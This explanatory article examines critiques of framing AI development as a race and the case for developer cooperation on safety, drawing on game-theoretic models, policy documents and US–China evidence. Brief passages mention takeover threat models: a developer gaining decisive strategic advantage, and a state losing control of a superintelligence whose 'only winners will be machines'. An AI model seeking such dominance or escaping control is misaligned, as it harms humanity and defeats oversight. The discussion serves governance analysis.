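# Critiques of the AI race framing and the case for cooperation between AI developers

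## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

The "AI race" is a common name for the competition among companies, and among governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). People who use the phrase usually mean that the first to reach the goal will gain far more than the second, and that anyone who slows down to test a system or obey a regulation risks losing. The goal they have in mind is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

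The race framing describes AI development as a contest that one company or country must win. Critics have answered it in two main ways. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race is itself dangerous and can help cause one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), argued that companies building advanced AI can often cooperate on safety while still competing. Judging either reply requires knowing how a race is supposed to make AI dangerous and why many serious people want to run it anyway.

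### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models the AI race mathematically. It first appeared in 2013 as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Teams choose only their level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the chance of disaster is one in five.

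A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors do not consider values of *e* above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

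Take two equally able teams with an enmity of 0.5, each of which can see what the other is doing. Both start at total safety. Each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.75, the average of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins outright and expects 0.9. Its rival now has to respond:

| Leading team's safety | Chance of disaster | Rival's payoff if it stays put | Rival's payoff if it undercuts by 0.1 |
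|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At every step, the trailing team does better by cutting its precautions below its rival's. The cuts must get smaller as safety runs out, but at this level of enmity, any cut of less than a quarter of the remaining safety is still better than matching the rival's level. The teams therefore keep cutting until they take no precautions and disaster is certain. Each then expects a payoff of 0, when each could have expected 0.75 if both had kept their original precautions.

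Armstrong and colleagues calculate the end point directly instead of following each step. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety at that point equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is again 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5. To catch up, the second team would have to drop its own safety to 0.25, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.25, no more than it expects from letting the leader win. The leader's safety would fall to 0.25 if enmity rose to 1 or if the lead were halved, so hostile rivals and close rivals both make the race more dangerous.

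The effect of information is less intuitive. Putting two teams and a maximum capability of 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on *μ*, the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety. More teams usually increase the risk. With five teams at enmity 1, for example, the risk when teams know nothing rises from 50% to 80%. A higher *μ* lowers the risk in every case, since skimping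 on safety then helps a team little compared with skill. The paper also warns that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

All of this follows from the strong assumptions that the race happens once, that safety work only slows a team down, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team.

### Price wars and safety races

The two-team example is a collective action problem, which Askell and colleagues define as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defecting means failing to maintain it. Development is responsible if it keeps the risk of harm tolerably low and provides adequate evidence that the risk is low. Askell and colleagues deliberately loosened an older definition,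 under which defecting is in each party's interest whatever the others do. Their definition requires only that defecting be in each party's interest given what it expects the others to do, so a change in expectations can change the outcome.

In a race to the bottom, each company cuts back on safety because its rivals have done so or seem about to. The companies finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier products.

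A collective action problem among companies can benefit other people. In a price war, each firm cuts its prices because its competitors do, and all of them earn less than if none had, but their customers get cheaper goods. Antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from avoiding this outcome by fixing prices together. A safety race has the same structure, but much of the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought the system, as with pollution. An agreement among competitors may therefore be objectionable when it concerns prices and desirable when it concerns safety.

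Time to market matters in the drug industry too, but drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They thought those pressures were weaker for AI, where customers and regulators struggle to tell how safe a system is.

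### Who is racing, and where to

The "teams" in the model could be companies or countries, and people easily switch between the two meanings in public debate. The two kinds of race need different remedies. A government can bind all the companies in its territory with one law, and a rule that slows every American company equally doesn't change which of them is ahead. No comparable authority governs both the United States and China. Someone worried about the race between countries may therefore oppose a rule that would ease the race between companies. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

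Races between states also carry their own dangers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to pressure to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and to the fear of a sudden shift in power, which has led states to start preventive wars in the past.

Another question is whether the race ends. In Armstrong's model, it ends with the first AI. The strongest argument for a finish line is that one developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the model, used for advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". If AI improved very abruptly, the first developer to make the jump might be years ahead by ordinary standards, and nobody would get a second try.

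In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for such an end point speculative. They suggested that AI development might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies hurry to stay ahead but there is no finish line. Companies in such a race are still tempted to skimp on safety, especially when they are close together. But a company that falls behind one year can recover the next, and rivals will have to deal with each other again, so they all have more reason to keep their word. Coming second may even have advantages, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

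### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for a race between states in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from military power, arguing that superintelligent systems could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as large an advantage as the American-led coalition's technology did in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground war lasted 100 hours and 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with tens of thousands of Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead might even let a state disable an opponent's nuclear weapons.

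Aschenbrenner argues that China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously, by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing the key algorithms. He also argues that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because a robotic army and police force would never mutiny. He favors democracies more for their ability to correct mistakes than for having the right values.

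Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead makes AI development safer, contrary to the usual complaint that racing is reckless. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months to check that its systems are under control. He thinks the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. An earlier treaty would be unstable, he argues, because a few months of secret work could give a country that cheated an overwhelming advantage. Cold War arms control was easier because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating changed nothing. Under the deal he proposes, China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a promise of non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits.

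The race model gives this argument some support, since a larger lead increases safety in the model. But safety depends on the lead divided by the enmity, and a campaign to pull ahead may raise both. If the lead doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. The model also assumes that the leader can use a lead only to take precautions, when a real government could use it to get further ahead.

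In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a gentler version called an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same equipment. Military superiority would be the stick, and the carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for a growing group of countries that supported the coalition. Its opponents would eventually find it better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. Amodei offered this as a "current guess", and he had a commercial stake in it, since scaling quickly is also Anthropic's business.

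Washington adopted the language of racing in the same period. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. All 12 members voted for the report. It defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence.

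*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, which America must win as it won the space race. According to the plan's introduction, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Unlike the space race, which had a finish line on the Moon, this race has no fixed end, because a country has to keep defending a market position. The plan mainly proposes removing regulation that slows companies down, though it also calls for research into how AI systems work and for government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks.

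### The disputed assumptions

American developers clearly compete hard with one another, but it is much less certain that China and the United States are racing each other to AGI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in 2026 that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. It also reported that the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they are pursuing AGI. The article draws on research that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is hardly a neutral source, but Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. This evidence weakens the claims of officials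 who describe a race to AGI as already under way more than it weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, which was about what Beijing would do once it took AGI seriously.

Critics also doubt that the winner would gain much. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Aschenbrenner's own warning that China could steal the algorithms supports the espionage argument, unless security improves a great deal. The more basic objection is that a state might build superintelligence first and then fail to control it. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that in an AGI race between the United States and China "the only winners will be machines". Someone who favors racing can accept this risk and still prefer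 to face it with a long lead. The two sides then disagree about how likely disaster is and whether anyone would use the lead to slow down.

The race model does not establish the remaining belief, that rivals cannot cooperate. Armstrong and colleagues modeled how teams behave when each acts alone, and suggested trust-building, joint projects and agreements as ways to reach a safer outcome. Aschenbrenner's case against an early treaty depends on the further claims that a few months' lead would be decisive and that cheating would be easy to hide. He still expects an eventual bargain with China, and differs from advocates of cooperation mainly in wanting to win first.

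## How could talk of a race help bring one about?

A company or government that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to cut corners too, so a false belief about a rival can do as much damage as a true one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early warning about the rhetoric that spreads such beliefs.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric had some basis in fact. Companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They asked what happens when people describe this competition as a race for strategic advantage, and they considered separately the dangers of the rhetoric, of an actual race, and of one side winning.

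Race rhetoric can do harm even if nobody speeds up, because it changes which policies seem feasible. Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, thought "race" might be an acceptable figure of speech while governments were drawing up strategies, but expected trouble once they had to put ethical principles into practice. A government in a hurry might skip the principles, or treat them as one more way to get ahead. An actual race also encourages participants to skimp on safety and makes conflict more likely. Another problem is what the winner does with its power. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly because he feared a permanent dictatorship, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

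Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also asked how AI researchers could respond, and how people might describe AI to encourage collaboration. Researchers have some influence because companies compete to hire them and officials rely on them to explain the technology. They can correct exaggerated claims about a foreign rival, or at least avoid repeating them in grant applications.

### From a claim to a race

Suppose officials in one country announce that another is racing to build AGI when it is not. The announcement frightens legislators, who vote for more spending, drop planned safety rules and stop the other country from buying advanced equipment. Companies and universities share less of their research. The other country's leaders see their rival speeding up and trying to hold them back, but they cannot tell whether it is afraid or wants to dominate them. To be safe, they start their own programme.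 Officials in the first country then cite that programme as proof that their original claim was right.

Talk of a race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a claim that is false when someone makes it and becomes true because people act on it. Armstrong's race model gives a rough idea of the danger, although he and his colleagues did not study mistaken beliefs. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. A leader that is ahead by 0.5, with an enmity of 0.5, would choose total safety. If talk of a race wrongly convinced it that its lead was only 0.25, it would cut its safety to 0.5 and create an even chance of disaster, although its rival was no closer than before. If the talk also raised its enmity to 1, its safety would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would reach 75%.

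*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes such a cycle in the computer chip trade. The paper compares how the US government, Chinese state media, and users of Reddit and the Chinese discussion site Zhihu talked about the Chinese company DeepSeek in the months after it released its R1 model in January 2025.

After the United States limited exports of advanced chips to China, the American chipmaker Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell there, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them. R1 was competitive with American models, although DeepSeek had used a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed those models needed. A House committee took this as evidence that the controls were being evaded. It accused Nvidia of skirting them and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said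 R1 showed that the controls had failed and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate on their own. Both governments took R1 as a reason to do more of what they were already doing. DeepSeek's later model, V4, reportedly works closely with chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, according to Zhang (2026).

Liu and Widder found a similar pattern with data centers. People fund data centers because they believe that progress depends on ever more computing power, then cite the data centers as evidence for that belief. DeepSeek needed so little computing power for R1 that the model might have weakened the belief. American officials argued instead that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build quickly, and probably no Chinese result would have persuaded them to slow down.

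### Who uses the race framing?

*Contending Frames*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured how often the press presented AI as a competition. Its researchers searched more than seven million LexisNexis news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four themes: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared roughly as often as the other three combined.

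The framing was dominant among the four themes, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them. Many of those articles were plain financial reporting. CSET concluded that policymakers might still have room to shape public discussion.

The study also found that specialist foreign policy outlets came to present AI in more varied ways, while general outlets converged on the theme of competition. CSET suggested that a hardening of foreign policy discussion between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged the general public to see AI as a contest. The data end two years before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how common the framing is now.

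Talk of an AI race has become routine, at least in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

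*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and traced the framing largely to "securitisation", in which officials and commentators turn a subject into a matter of national security. Others put more weight on money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had earlier identified the industry and the American defense establishment as the loudest proponents of the race.

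*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by ÓhÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the China race to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's article, which draws on the paper, goes back to 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

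A record like this shows who gains from a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Transformer accepts that some of the people making it are sincere. Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to lift a ban on one of them. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Huang argued the United States would be better off if China depended on American designs.

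The premise of a race supports both policies, so it cannot be the reason for choosing one over the other. In these cases, talk of a race seems to be more a way to get attention for a policy than the cause of it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The American government also hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

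### Is China racing?

ÓhÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's official plans give this claim a good deal of support. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which were useful to a country whether or not it had them first. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than superhuman ability.

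Spending figures support the same conclusion. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

But a shortage of chips could explain much of this restraint. Feith, who favors strict chip controls, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, and notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said access to chips is the main limit on their ambitions. A government with so few chips has little computing capacity to pool and little reason to announce a race it expects to lose. The absence of a centralized computing project is therefore good evidence of what China is doing now, but weaker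 evidence of what it would do with more chips.

Chinese companies are also close behind, so American officials who worry about the gap are responding to something real. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) described new open models from Z.ai and Moonshot in mid-2026 as highly capable, and by the end of the year the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones.

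Chinese developers can be close behind and still have a different goal. Chan told Transformer that they were racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need to interact with the world through a body, so they doubt that larger language models will lead to it.

On the public evidence, "fiction" is therefore a fair word for a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, but not for the competition between Chinese and American companies. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that a race to AGI was under way, though they noted that the rhetoric had moved in that direction and that some people believed one had begun. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing AGI race as mainly among companies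 headquartered in the United States.

### Does the talk cause racing or report it?

Within days of R1's release, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison also serves, probably unintentionally, as a warning about overestimating a rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". Some intelligence estimates projected that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers and that the United States was ahead.

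The United States expanded its missile force anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, who was defense secretary for most of that time, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, began a huge build-up of its own.

Most of the self-fulfilling mechanism is visible in the missile gap episode, including the rival's response, but talk of a gap helped enlarge an arms race that already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile and heavily armed long before anyone spoke of a gap, and Khrushchev encouraged the mistake because he wanted to look strong.

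Something similar may be true of AI. American fears of losing to China grew after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so talk of a race was partly a reaction to a real plan. China had also wanted its own chip industry for years before Washington restricted exports in 2022. It would have responded to those restrictions whatever reason Washington gave for them, so talk of a race contributed to the cycle only as far as it helped bring them about.

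The best evidence that the race framing affects safety is that officials cite the race as their reason for accepting risk. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to integrate AI into a range of systems on the grounds that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of the people using it. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2019), had warned that the real danger was that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that anyone would fall behind. Hegseth made the kind of argument that critics had feared, though he may have wanted to move fast for other reasons.

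There is less evidence of an effect in China. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its plan to win the race. She heard a Chinese participant complain that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism precisely.

In September 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop fueling confrontation. State media have an obvious interest in making China look like the reasonable party, but they would be unlikely to call for cooperation if they were preparing the public for an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues predict, but have not observed, that China may yet feel compelled to join such a race if the race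 narrative takes hold. So far, talk of a race has helped bring one about in chips but not in AGI.

The theory that talk of a race helps cause one is least useful for explaining how companies behave. American developers would hurry even if nobody mentioned China, because they compete for customers, investors and staff. But talk of a race with China gives them an argument against rules that would slow them all down.

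### Competition without an arms race

One objection is that the United States and China are competing whatever anyone calls it. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) argued in 2026 that AI is "first-past-the-post" for these two countries, while other countries can only choose which forms of dependence to accept. If that is right, asking officials to avoid the word "race" would not change their incentives and might make the public less alert to a real threat.

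Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, answers this objection in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. She accepts that competition between countries is inevitable but opposes describing it as an arms race. She says that description encourages nationalism, sidelines middle powers such as Britain and leaves less room for collaboration. In an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, she added that "anything goes" in pursuit of winning an arms race. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, adds that states can become locked into competitions as much because of pressure at home as because of any real need. Kennedy's election campaign and lobbying by technology companies are both examples of such domestic pressure.

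Competition differs from an arms race in substance as well as tone. A missile's value depends mainly on the other side's missiles, whereas a hospital that diagnoses patients better with AI gains whether or not hospitals abroad have the same system. The countries involved also depend on one another. A Bennett School of Public Policy article from July 2026 notes that every national digital infrastructure needs traded components, many of them so specialized that only a few manufacturers make them. Countries already compete in medicines and aircraft without treating safety rules as a concession to their rivals.

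Harding's reply is less convincing for military AI, where one side's gain can be the other's loss, and it would fail if whoever built superintelligence first gained a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who expects that will see an arms race no matter how peaceful AI's other uses are.

At a 2026 conference on China policy recorded by the Sinica Podcast, the moderator asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for the two countries' relations in technology. One answer was yes, because both sides believe it is. Sacks replied that rivalry serves specific actors and interests. Both can be correct. A belief that two governments share will shape what they do, whoever benefited from spreading it, and a government that gives it up alone may fear being left behind. Better language can make an agreement easier to propose, but each side will still want a way to check that the other has slowed down.

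## When does it pay rivals to cooperate on safety?

Rivals who stop talking about a race still have to decide how much to spend on safety, and each will worry about what happens if the others spend less. Askell and colleagues worked out when a company in that position does better by being careful. They mostly assumed that companies care only about profit, which let them study something close to the worst case. They did not believe this assumption, and warned that treating companies that way could make it true.

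Customers, courts and regulators give even a company that cares only about profit some reason to make its products safe, but Askell and her co-authors doubted that this pressure would be enough for AI. A developer may not know how dangerous its own system is, because nobody can fully explain the system's decisions or test every possible input. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to pin on one company. A catastrophe could cost more than the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it should. Regulators have to understand a difficult technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

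### The payoffs

Suppose two companies each decide whether to cooperate, by developing responsibly, or to defect. The first company's payoff depends on both decisions:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **Company defects** | *c* | *d* |

If *p* is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate, cooperating pays when:

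*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is what the company can expect from cooperating, and the right side is what it can expect from defecting. Askell and colleagues derived five factors that favor cooperation, one for each term:

| Factor | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | The company is more confident that its rival will cooperate |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Both gain more if both are careful |
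| Low exposure | *b* rises | A company that is careful alone loses less |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A company that is careless alone gains less |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Both lose more if both are careless |

Some illustrative numbers show how much the payoffs matter. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Cooperating pays when |
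|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Never |
| Penalty for undercutting a careful rival | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | *p* > 1/2 |
| Shared safety tools | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | *p* > 1/3 |
| Threat to halt all releases if both are careless | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | *p* > 0 |

The companies start in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. They could change the game by signing an agreement that imposes a penalty of 3 on a company that skips its safety tests while its rival performs them. Defecting alone would then be worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so each company would want to cooperate if it were confident enough that the other would. Shared testing tools would save a careful company time and reduce its loss if its rival cheats. If a government also promised to halt every release when both companies skip their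 tests, a company would have nothing to lose by cooperating, and it would want to cooperate if there were even a slight chance that its rival would.

Real measures usually change several payoffs at once. A regulator that fined every company 3 for skipping tests would reduce *d* as well as *c*. With the starting payoffs, that fine would make cooperating the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither company would need to trust the other.

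Trust alone would not help at the starting point, because a company gains 1 by defecting if it is certain its rival will defect, and 2 if it is certain its rival will cooperate. Askell and colleagues recognized that trust can backfire in games where each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, but in this example it also backfires in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Promises and goodwill become useful once something else has made cheating less profitable than mutual cooperation.

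### Changing the payoffs

One of the four strategies Askell and colleagues proposed is to promote accurate beliefs about AI's risks and about what rivals want. A company may defect because it wrongly thinks safety problems are minor or that its rival's interests are entirely opposed to its own. It also helps if companies know they share a concern. Public statements can show this, as when signatories of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles endorsed avoiding an arms race.

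Another strategy is joint research on problems that every developer faces, such as how to verify what a system can do or how to counter convincing fake videos. The results make careful development cheaper, and working together helps each company understand what the others are doing. Companies find joint research difficult when their research is hard to separate from their product plans.

The third strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. Developers could explain their release decisions, invite visitors to their labs or pay outsiders to find flaws. Askell and colleagues suggested that rivals open up gradually, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step. They did not want complete openness, since some information is private or dangerous.

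Companies, governments and customers can also reward high standards and punish low ones. Rewards might include praise, sales or early access to the newest computer chips, and punishments might include fines. Askell and colleagues thought that such incentives, if they worked well, would help with all five factors.

Evidence from two older industries suggests that voluntary standards work better with a regulator behind them. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry has Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues reported that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. They suggested this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. Responsible Care has no such agreement. The industries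 differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the regulator made the difference, but it fits the payoff table, since a company that can leave or ignore a scheme without penalty still has the original value of *c*.

### More than one round

The table treats cooperation as all or nothing, although a company can spend any amount on safety. It also assumes that each company knows what the other is doing and chooses deliberately. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies might defect by accident because they failed to foresee the results of a small safety budget, and that rivals might disagree about whether someone had broken an agreement. They also assumed that the first company to release a system gains at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers do just as well, companies have less reason to hurry.

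Askell and colleagues expected the single-round table to make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can punish cheating. If each company cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, defecting under the starting payoffs gains 2 in the current round but loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is then the better choice if there is always more than an even chance of another round. Rapid progress could remove this protection, since one big advance might decide the contest before anyone could retaliate. Askell and colleagues noted that development would then be more like a single round.

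In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a model that drops some of these simplifications. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see the other's progress. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh studied when the firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to. Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up.

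The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, but pace themselves when it is high because neither wants to lose its future profits. Between those levels, either pattern can sustain itself. Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year but carry a constant risk of disaster, and that pacing would halve that growth. If the firms start out level with safety knowledge, both would be better off pacing if the risk from racing were more than 5% a year, the growth they would give up. Each might still race if it expected the other to.

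The model also supports the case for openness, because pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems until release. A firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Under that assumption, a disaster that spared their profits would give them no reason to slow down. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to other people.

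### Does racing defeat itself?

The same table can describe the United States and China if cooperating means not racing to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's case for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since it implies that the United States should try to win no matter what China does. His critics argue that even a selfish state should prefer mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the case for racing's assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that well-informed states put their survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. If one state's project could let it disarm a rival, the rival has a reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. The rival might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes that states do. It might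 also hold back if it did not know about the project, though a project of that size would be hard to hide, or if it expected to win the race itself, in which case it might actually win.

The other dangers would remain even if nobody attacked. An AI able to defeat a great power's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

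Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects while its rival cooperates, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while its rival defects. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even very imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to cooperate.

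Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to be easier than in most arms control. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets, which is difficult when a technology is spread throughout an economy. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that other states could observe from a distance and tell apart from those used for ordinary AI. They admit that inspections would become harder if developers learned to train such a system with less computing power or across many sites.

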